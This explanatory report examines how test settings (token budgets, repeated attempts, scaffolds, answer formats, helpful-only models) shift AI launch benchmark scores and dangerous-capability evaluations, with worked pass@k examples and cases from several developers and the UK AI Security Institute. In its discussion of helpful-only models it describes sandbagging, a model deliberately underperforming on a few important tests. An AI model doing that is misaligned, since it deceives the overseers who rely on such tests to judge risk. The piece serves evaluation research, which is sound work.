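# Test settings behind AI launch benchmarks and dangerous capability reports

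## Launch scores, danger tests and the settings behind them

AI developers usually publish two documents when they release a model. The launch post advertises the model and its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The system card, which some developers call a model card or a risk report, is a long safety document. It includes the results of dangerous capability tests, which measure whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or automating AI research.

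All of these scores depend on the tester as well as the model. A model that can run code, think for hours and try a task ten times will usually solve more than the same model answering once without tools. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computation or further training. The developer decides how much elicitation to do for each test. If it uses stronger settings for the scores it advertises than for dangerous capability tests of the same model, or the reverse, the result is an elicitation asymmetry.

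### What each score is for

Developers write launch posts for people who may pay for the model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for a model released in September 2026, advertised 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. Two months later, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI pitched businesses and developers on top performance at lower cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) combines examples of finished engineering and physics work with a price per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

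System cards have different readers: safety researchers, regulators, outside commentators and the managers who decide on the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good example because it has more than 200 pages and gives almost every test setting. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer and is available to vetted organisations. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. It also ties its danger levels to the framework it uses to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, so regulators are presumably among the intended readers. The card also has a chapter of ordinary benchmarks, so a number counts as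 a launch score if it is used to advertise the model, whichever document it appears in.

Danger tests help a developer decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them, all without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-2, concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the few world-class specialists such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold.

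Developers cite launch scores to claim that a model can do something, and often cite danger tests to claim that it cannot. Barring leaked answers or a faulty grader, one success proves an ability, and a developer who runs a launch benchmark under poor conditions only understates what its model can do. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools, time and number of tries it was given. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper bound on some measure of a model's risk in a particular deployment, which a half-hearted test cannot do.

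Danger tests sometimes find that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced that the model had reached the Critical cybersecurity level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI later rated two sibling models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level for AI self-improvement, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Weak test settings would barely weaken the finding about Astra, since a model that reaches a threshold with poor tools has still reached it. But the finding about Sol depends on how hard OpenAI tried to get the model to reach the threshold.

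### Opposite interests in the two numbers

A high launch score attracts customers, while a high danger score leads to more safeguards, restricted access and perhaps a delayed release. The safeguards also annoy customers, and Anthropic admits that the classifiers that screen Fable 5.1's conversations will block some harmless requests. More tools and more attempts tend to raise both scores, so a developer that sets the conditions of each test separately has a commercial reason to allow more of them in launch tests than in danger tests.

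This motive is not evidence that anyone acted on it, and developers also have reasons to find and report dangers. A developer that misses a danger and releases the model anyway may face lawsuits, regulators and a ruined reputation. Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed its lower biological threshold, CB-1, although it finds it hard to say with full confidence whether they have. A frightening result can also help sell a product, as the appearance of ExploitBench in OpenAI's launch post suggests. A danger test may also be weak because long runs cost money, expert graders are scarce, and safety teams work against a release date.

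### The settings

Tools are the easiest setting to see. A model without tools can only write an answer, while one with tools can search the web, run programs or crop an image. This can have a large effect on scores. In Anthropic's tests on Chartography, a chart-reading benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that connects a model to its tools, stores its notes and lets it act over many steps. Two testers who both report "with tools" may use very different scaffolds.

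Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Anthropic's standard configuration for capability benchmarks is maximum effort, but more effort does not always raise the score. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, because at higher settings it made small, unrequested changes to other files, which the grader counts as failures. A tester may therefore have to try several settings to find the one that brings out the most ability on a given task.

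Testers limit how long a run can last, in tokens, minutes or turns of conversation with the tools. The different units make these limits hard to compare, and the limits vary enormously even on one benchmark. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) took 64,000 tokens as the typical published limit. Anthropic allowed one million. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, allowed five million, and up to 100 million on other tasks. They warn that a low score under a tight limit may reflect the set-up, since the model may have run out of tokens or time.

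Danger tests have similar limits. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens per attempt on a test of RNA design, which bears on the CB-2 threshold. On a second test, about the protein shells of viruses, it gave the model 24 hours and two million tokens. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic dropped the usual six-hour limit on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the model rebuilds a program from its compiled form. These figures alone don't establish a bias, because the tasks differ, people taking the RNA test had only two to three hours, and the one-million-token allowance equals the cap on Humanity's Last Exam.

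A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how the tester combines them. Anthropic averages most of its benchmark scores over five trials, which measures how well the model does in a single attempt, with less noise than one trial would give. Counting a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds would be far more generous. In the RNA test, Anthropic sampled eight attempts and set two marks of notable capability. The model's mean had to beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants for the lower mark and the best participant for the higher. On the prediction half of the test, Mythos 5.1's mean cleared the lower mark but not the higher. One of its eight attempts beat the top human, so it would have cleared both marks if scored by its best attempt. Using the mean can be defended as a measure of reliability, but the higher mark compares the model's average with the best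 result among 57 people, which may reflect luck or ability.

A model can also make several attempts within a single run. McFadyen and colleagues let a model resubmit up to 999 times in one run and tested two versions of this setup. In the first, the model was told after each submission whether it was right. In the second, it was told only that its answer had been saved, and it had to decide when to stop. A score from the first version applies to someone who can check answers along the way, such as a hacker who sees at once whether an attack has worked.

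Parallel computation means running several attempts or agents at once and selecting or combining their results. The result depends on the selection method as well as the number of runs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a version of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short problems. It solved 37.7% with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the problem's own tests were used to pick out a correct program wherever there was one, but only 44.5% when the 
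selector chose the answer to which the model had given the highest average probability. Agents can also cooperate. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tried a team of five agents that exchanged messages and code, and a lead agent that could create any number of helpers.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that declines to answer a virology question fails it even if it knows the answer. They can also disrupt launch benchmarks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 news article, several outside organisations could not fully evaluate the earlier Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Danger testers usually address refusals by using a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. Anthropic used one for its expert trials and its automated CB-1 tests of Mythos 5.1, where refusals had held scores down.

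This remedy also has weaknesses. Anthropic's helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training, still sometimes refused requests, and may have been worse than the final model at some kinds of scientific judgement. A deeper problem, according to Redwood Research, is that training a model to be helpful should remove habits that appear across many tasks, such as a general aversion to harmful requests, but may not remove more selective ones. It is less likely to remove deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, if the model does it only on a few important tests. Developers can then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the dangerous skill itself. This goes beyond what most launch scores require, but it depends on having suitable training tasks.

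### What repeated attempts do to a score

The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 allows one attempt. A tester could run each task exactly k times and count, but the result would swing a good deal from one experiment to the next. Chen and colleagues proposed running each task n times, where n is at least k and preferably much larger, counting the c successes, and computing

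pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then averaging over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no success. Suppose a model succeeds in two of ten attempts. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten, and 70 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or 66.7%.

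Putting the observed success rate, here 20%, into the formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ gives a 59.0% chance of at least one success in four attempts. The formula is exact when the true chance of success is known, so it suits a worked example. Chen and colleagues showed that with an observed rate, the formula's result is too low on average when estimating success over more than one attempt. The gap becomes small when each task is attempted many times (they used 200).

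If a model has a 15% chance of solving any given task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.85^k. That is 15% for one attempt, 47.8% for four, 55.6% for five and 80.3% for ten. If a developer has set a threshold at 50%, the same model is below it with four attempts or fewer and above it with five or more.

Now take a second model, which always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the others. A hundred attempts will not help it.

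| Attempts allowed | 15% chance on every task | Always solves 15% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 47.8% | 15% |
| 10 | 80.3% | 15% |

Readers cannot distinguish these models by their pass@1 scores. They need the success rate on each task to know how much a danger test with one attempt has missed. Real benchmarks usually lie between the two extremes. Chen and colleagues give three sample problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be nearly 100% on the first problem, about 84% on the second and only 5% on the third.

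Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research, look closer to the second model. A given model solved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. The published split doesn't show how much extra attempts would help in the lower group, because it combines tasks with a true success rate of zero and tasks with a rate as high as 20%. At a rate of 20%, the model would have an 89% chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts.

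The formula also assumes independent attempts, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that each must be a fresh draw from the same model on the same prompt. That assumption fails when a model reads the result of one attempt before making the next, or when a team of agents shares notes. Scores in these cases may be higher or lower than the formula predicts, so they have to be measured directly.

### Two different faults

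Under-elicitation means testing a model with settings too weak to show what it can do, or at least what a determined misuser could get it to do. Elicitation asymmetry instead compares the settings used in danger tests with those the developer used for its launch scores. People often confuse the two complaints, but either can hold without the other.

If a developer gives the first model in the table one attempt on every test, in both the launch post and the system card, its settings are consistent but its danger score is far too low, since anyone willing to try ten times would succeed at 80% of the tasks. If another developer gives the second model ten attempts for the launch post and one for the danger test, the settings differ, but the danger score isn't misleading because it would have been 15% either way. McFadyen and colleagues found similar variation in practice. Scores on some benchmarks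 kept rising well past the usual budget limits, while on others larger budgets helped little.

A developer may also try harder on the danger test than on the launch benchmark. For the danger test, it might remove refusals, fine-tune the model on the hazardous task and allow a long run, while running the benchmark on the product as sold. Even then, the danger test may underestimate what the model can do.

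Asymmetry is easier to establish than under-elicitation. Nobody observes the limit of a model's ability, so until somebody runs the model with better settings, a charge of under-elicitation rests partly on a guess about what those settings would have produced. A charge of asymmetry needs only two published sets of conditions. Asymmetry also bears on under-elicitation, because a developer that used a strong set-up to win a benchmark clearly had that set-up and was able to run it. Leaving it out of a related danger test therefore needs an explanation.

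### Five questions for an alleged mismatch

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing a launch score with a safety score for the same model on the same or nearly the same task, when the settings of both are known. Few pairs of scores meet these conditions. Readers can use five questions to separate the strong allegations from the weak ones.

1. Is it the same model? A name is not enough. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, yet scored 55.8% and 60.9% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, and their different safeguards are the likeliest cause. Training stages matter as well. Anthropic introduces its findings on catastrophic risk with the statement that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but its detailed account gives several biology scores from the earlier helpful-only version.

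2. Is it the same task? A long programming job and a two-hour RNA puzzle call for different limits, and a gap between them proves little. Even under one benchmark's name the contents can shift. Anthropic left out 34 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks because the original programs failed too many of their own tests, and on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, the choice of AI grader alone can move scores by 10 to 25 points.

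3. Which settings differ, and in which direction? They can differ in opposite directions at once, for instance when a danger test uses a helpful-only model but a smaller token budget. The net effect is then an empirical matter, and counting the settings on each side will not settle it.

4. Would the difference change a threshold decision? A model far below a threshold may stay below it with every advantage, and one that has already crossed it has no further to go. Some decisions hardly depend on a score at all. Anthropic calls its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient, and rested its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 largely on weaknesses that experts saw, such as a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement. It added that better prompting and scaffolds helped with some of these failings, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Writing about the next version, Mowshowitz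 (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered it. Where no such number exists, nobody outside the company can work out whether stronger settings would have altered the decision.

5. Did the developer disclose the difference? Disclosure does not make a weak test strong. It does let readers discount the result, ask for a better test or run one themselves, and it separates a choice that the developer is prepared to defend from one that outsiders have to discover. The detail has to be sufficient for the purpose: "with tools" or "high effort" tells a reader little without the token limit, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

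## How much the settings change a score

A mismatch between the settings used for launch benchmarks and dangerous capability tests matters only if the settings change scores substantially. In 2026, several groups measured this effect by keeping the model fixed and varying token budgets, the number of attempts, scaffolds and answer formats.

### Larger token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran all six in the same simple scaffold on samples from five benchmarks that developers advertise. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of real software engineering problems, and HealthBench of medical conversations with a doctor's checklist for grading each reply. The other two were FrontierMath and Humanity's Last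 Exam. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on its answers and five without. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the early part with a summary so the run could continue.

Some published evaluations limit minutes or turns instead of tokens, so the researchers converted these limits into tokens and measured how much the models' scores rose with higher limits. The last column below is the gain divided by log₁₀ of the ratio between the two limits, calculated roughly from the other three columns.

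| Benchmark | Typical published limit (tokens) | Limit in the experiment (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

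On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The gain on Terminal-Bench was also small, but there the typical limit of 7.3 million tokens was already close to the new one, and scores were still climbing when the runs stopped. That limit is the top of a range that starts at about 930,000 tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a lower starting point in its own summary. *More compute, more capability* compared one million tokens with ten million and gave an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. So a developer that stops a programming test at one million tokens may get a much lower score than it would at ten million, but stopping at seven million makes little difference.

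The average gains for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have margins of about 11 and 10 points either way, so some models gained far more than others. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each one is worth more than eight points. All of the figures come from a single plain scaffold, and a better one might produce larger gains from extra tokens.

Readers usually cannot tell where on such a curve a published score lies. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including system cards, launch posts and leaderboards, that reported results on these benchmarks or on AISI's cyber tests. They found no token limit stated in 42 and no number of runs per task in 34.

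### Cyber tests at different budgets

None of those five benchmarks tests dangerous capabilities. The closest evidence on such tests comes from AISI's private cybersecurity tasks, which are self-contained puzzles in finding and exploiting weaknesses. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments with the security company Irregular in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8% or so of the tasks.

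AISI gave the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, that is a gain of about 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, but a test that stopped at two million would place the model far below the threshold. In AISI's actual tests, a run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which would not deter a serious attacker. Evaluators pay much more in total because they need many tasks and several runs of each. AISI also cautioned that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

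AISI also expresses cyber ability as a time horizon. This is the time a human expert would need for tasks at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For this measure, AISI keeps a low limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that the limit makes models from different dates comparable, and that without it the newest models succeed too often to calculate a horizon. It also states that the resulting horizons understate what the models can do. A low fixed limit is reasonable for drawing a trend line but a poor choice for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because that depends on what the model could do for someone willing to spend more on tokens.

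By July, AISI had estimated that the best models' horizon rose from roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI also estimated that one recent model's horizon rose sixfold with the larger budget, from about 40 minutes to about four hours, which is within the range of the tasks.

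Low token budgets cut off long tasks first. AISI found that the longer a task would take a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs to complete it. This held across AISI's own cyber tasks and software tasks from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

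A low token limit does not always reduce a score, though. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so a higher limit could not have raised its score on them.

The smooth overall curves hide much sharper changes on single tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs at a given task tend to use similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. Each task therefore becomes solvable over a fairly narrow range of token budgets, and the average rises smoothly because those ranges differ between tasks. This is why many short runs cannot replace a long one. If a task usually takes 20 million tokens, ten runs of two million will probably all fail, even though they use 20 million in total, and the pass@k formula applied to those failures would give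 zero.

### Newer models and old limits

A token limit that was high enough for one generation of models may be too low for the next. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at the largest budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Newer models also saved tokens, but less consistently. On FrontierMath, the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models generally kept improving.

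The pattern does not hold on every benchmark. The researchers measured how steeply each model's curve rose once it had begun to solve tasks, and ranked the models by steepness and by release date. On AISI's cyber puzzles the two rankings almost matched, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and near zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Outside the cyber tests, each correlation is based on only six models, so the moderate ones are weak evidence.

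The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI's trend line for cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, reached a more cautious result in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. In every release period, performance levelled off past some number of tokens, and the gain per token showed no consistent trend over time. But the largest useful token budget grew, and that growth alone makes a fixed limit miss more of a newer model's ability. Suppose one model stops improving at one million tokens and its successor at ten million. A limit of one million measures the older model fully and the newer one only in part, even if both gained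 at the same rate up to that point.

### Retries, feedback and parallel runs

McFadyen and colleagues also measured the effects of letting a model submit more than one answer within a run and of splitting one token budget among ten separate runs.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback (points) | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback (points) | Gain from splitting the budget into ten runs (points) |
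|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

Resubmitting answers raised scores on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, three or four submissions were enough to get 90% of the gain. Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. Terminal-Bench took five with feedback and 14 without, presumably because feedback reduces the time a model wastes on wrong answers.

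The scoring behind these gains was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model then replaced that answer with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. To use the best answer, someone would need a way to recognise it. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among the answers recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

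Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. It is less realistic on Humanity's Last Exam, because people with a hard question about chemistry or ancient languages rarely have someone who can tell them when an answer is wrong. Programmers can run tests on their code, and in AISI's cyber tasks the model also received feedback when it succeeded.

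Parallel runs helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, whose questions a model can answer without a long series of actions. They helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. That result does not apply when a developer gives each parallel run a full budget, which uses up to ten times as much in total and cannot lower the chance that at least one run succeeds.

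### Scaffolds and answer formats

A scaffold can also lower a score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from six developers, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each model ran on its own and in three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first could revise it. The map-reduce scaffold split the question into parts, had the model work on each separately, and combined the results.

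The benchmarks measured safe behaviour: social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Because they did not measure dangerous capability, a lower score in this study doesn't show whether a scaffold makes a model better at hacking or biology.

Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected, after removing records such as empty answers and those from the wrong model or prompt. On its own, a model gave a safe response 75.9% of the time on average. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this rate by 0.8 points, which was within the two-point range that Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, to 68.6%.

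Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from a change in question format. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold divided a question, the parts usually reached the model without the answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness and reran five of the models. Opus 4.6 answered 189 safely on its own, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. This change recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models and none for Llama 4. Gringras also told the models to consider the options, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction.

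In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. In open-ended form, scores for resisting sycophancy were 19.6 points higher, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 9.2 points lower. Grading may explain part of these gaps, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones. Gringras did not test hazardous knowledge in both forms, but the MMLU result still suggests that the form could noticeably change scores on such a test.

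The averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. Under map-reduce, the sycophancy score of Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points while that of Llama 4 rose by 18.8. The multi-agent scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer, although it looks harmless overall.

### Why no single correction factor works

The settings that matter most depend on the kind of test. For long, multi-step tasks, such as cyberattacks and some programming, the token limit can decide the result, but a model needs a scaffold that lets it keep working past its memory limit to make use of a large token limit. For questions that call for a single answer, the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them can matter more, and the answer format may matter too. Many tests for dangerous biology capabilities are of this second kind, but none of these experiments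 included one, so their results apply to biology only by analogy.

Outsiders cannot estimate a danger score under launch settings by multiplying the score from a weak set-up by a fixed factor, because the effect of the settings varies between tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget into ten runs raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%, a factor of 1.45. Applying that factor to the 67.3% score on SWE-Bench Pro would give about 98%, but the measured result was 70.1%. A multiplier also fails on the tasks that matter most in a danger test, those that a model solves only with a large budget. The model scores zero on them under a low limit, so any multiplier would give an estimate of zero under launch settings too.

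A factor measured on one model also can't safely be applied to the next. That would work only if each new model needed the same fraction of its predecessor's spending to reach any given score, as METR (2026) points out. In practice, newer models seem to reach some scores that older ones could hardly have reached however much was spent. Jorgensen and colleagues likewise found that it is hard to predict from older models which additional tasks a new model will solve. Small tests are still useful for ranking models, since 20 runs cut off at one million tokens were enough to tell successive generations apart. Predicting what a model will do with 50 million tokens is much harder.

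Even a full curve from one long experiment can mislead. METR notes that an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so its progress after the first day may understate what it would have done with a one-day limit. METR does not know how large this effect is. AISI tests at several budgets and looks for the point where a model stops reaching harder tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets. Both approaches require new runs, and only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can run an unreleased model.

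## Coding and AI research tests: one attempt or several

Developers test whether their models can do AI research because a model that greatly sped up that work would, in Anthropic's view, make security risks harder to track and control. Most of these tests involve everyday engineering, such as fixing bugs, speeding up programs and training small models. They resemble the coding benchmarks in launch posts much more closely than virology tests do, so the same model sometimes gets an advertised score and a safety score on nearly the same tasks. Much of the dispute about these tests comes from the number of attempts the model gets at each task.

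### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering problems. In each one, an agent receives a working solution and tries to improve it. The agent scores 0 if it does no better than the starting solution, 1 if it matches a human expert, and 0.5 if it achieves half of the expert's improvement. Anthropic says the problems are aimed at work that takes a person two to eight hours.

A tester who runs several attempts can report the average or the best. Taking the best is easier to justify here than on an exam, because many research tasks produce something measurable, such as the running time of a program, and a researcher would simply keep the fastest version. The choice can change the score several times over. Take a model that reaches 0.75 in one attempt out of five and achieves nothing in the other four:

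| Attempts | Average score | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The time limit also affects scores. With more hours, an agent can try more ideas, measure the results and discard the failures. Several short attempts give an agent a fresh start if it has chosen an approach that doesn't work, but, as with token budgets, they cannot replace one long attempt when an improvement takes hours to build.

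The figures in the table are invented, but Google DeepMind reported a change of the same size. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, collected examples of what he considered poor elicitation. According to the site's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, DeepMind first gave its model one attempt on its only AI research test and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72, nearly five times as high. The case shows that a single-attempt score can be much lower than one that allows several attempts. But it is poor evidence that developers keep using weak settings in danger tests, since DeepMind itself replaced the low score with the high one.

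Stein-Perlman's RE-Bench example is harder to interpret. Anthropic ran four of the seven tasks and got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Sonnet 3.6). METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same four tasks, which is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for that model and a much larger gap than the 0.03 between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

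The first figure matches the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where Anthropic reported an average of 0.2386 and described the improvement over the earlier model as very mild and within the noise. Anthropic also warned that infrastructure differences made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's, and that it had modified the tasks. It hoped to reduce the differences in a future release. AI Lab Watch assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but said there might be a good reason and asked the company to explain.

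Anthropic's score may have been lower because its scaffold or prompts were weaker, because its hardware or modified tasks made the problems harder, or because METR counted the best of several attempts while Anthropic took an average. Only some of these explanations would mean that Anthropic underestimated its model. The example concerns under-elicitation rather than elicitation asymmetry, because the higher score came from an outside tester and not from Anthropic's advertising. Anthropic set no numerical pass mark for RE-Bench in the card, so outsiders cannot tell whether a score of 0.5 or more would have affected its decision.

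Newer models have largely saturated the benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page built from METR's published run logs, reports that 45% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs passed a fixed mark, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These pass rates are on a different scale from the scores above. But once a model passes 97% of the time, testers can no longer use RE-Bench to show that it lacks these skills, however many attempts they allow.

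### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic used the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified both to advertise Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to judge its danger, which allows a closer comparison. In each task, the model writes a fix for a real bug report from a Python project, and a set of tests checks whether the fix works.

For the launch, Anthropic reported an ordinary score, with one attempt per problem, and another that used far more computation. For the second, the model wrote many candidate fixes for each problem. Anthropic discarded those that failed the tests the model was allowed to see, then submitted the highest-ranked of the rest. It used a similar method on two other launch benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (competition mathematics), where the model generated 256 answers and a separate scoring model picked one.

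The dangerous capability test used 42 SWE-bench Verified problems that would take an engineer more than an hour. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers or otherwise dramatically speed up AI development. It would rule both out if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

| | High-compute launch score | Danger test |
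|---|---|---|
| Problems | SWE-bench Verified | 42 of its longer problems |
| Attempts per problem | Many | 20 |
| How Anthropic combined them | Discarded failures and submitted the best-ranked fix | Averaged the success rate |
| Pass mark | None | More than 50% |

In the dangerous capability test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved an average of 9.65 of the 42 problems, or 23%, and Anthropic concluded that the model was well below the threshold.

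This is a real elicitation asymmetry, because Anthropic tested the same model on problems from the same benchmark but used its method for turning many attempts into one better answer only for the launch. Anthropic did make other efforts to improve the model's performance in the danger test. It gave the model tools, rewrote its prompts after studying failures, and experimented with self-reflection and an external memory. Some of the problems may take little more than an hour, which makes the set somewhat easier than the threshold it represented, and failure on easier problems is stronger evidence of a limit.

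It is hard to say whether the launch method would have raised the model's score above 50%, which would have required solving more than 11 additional problems. If the model had a 23% chance on every problem, it would solve 54% of them at least once in three independent attempts, but extra attempts would add nothing if every success came from the same 10 or so problems. A real selector would also miss some of the correct fixes. With 20 attempts on each problem, Anthropic had the data to calculate how many problems the model solved at least once, but readers can't work out that number from the published average.

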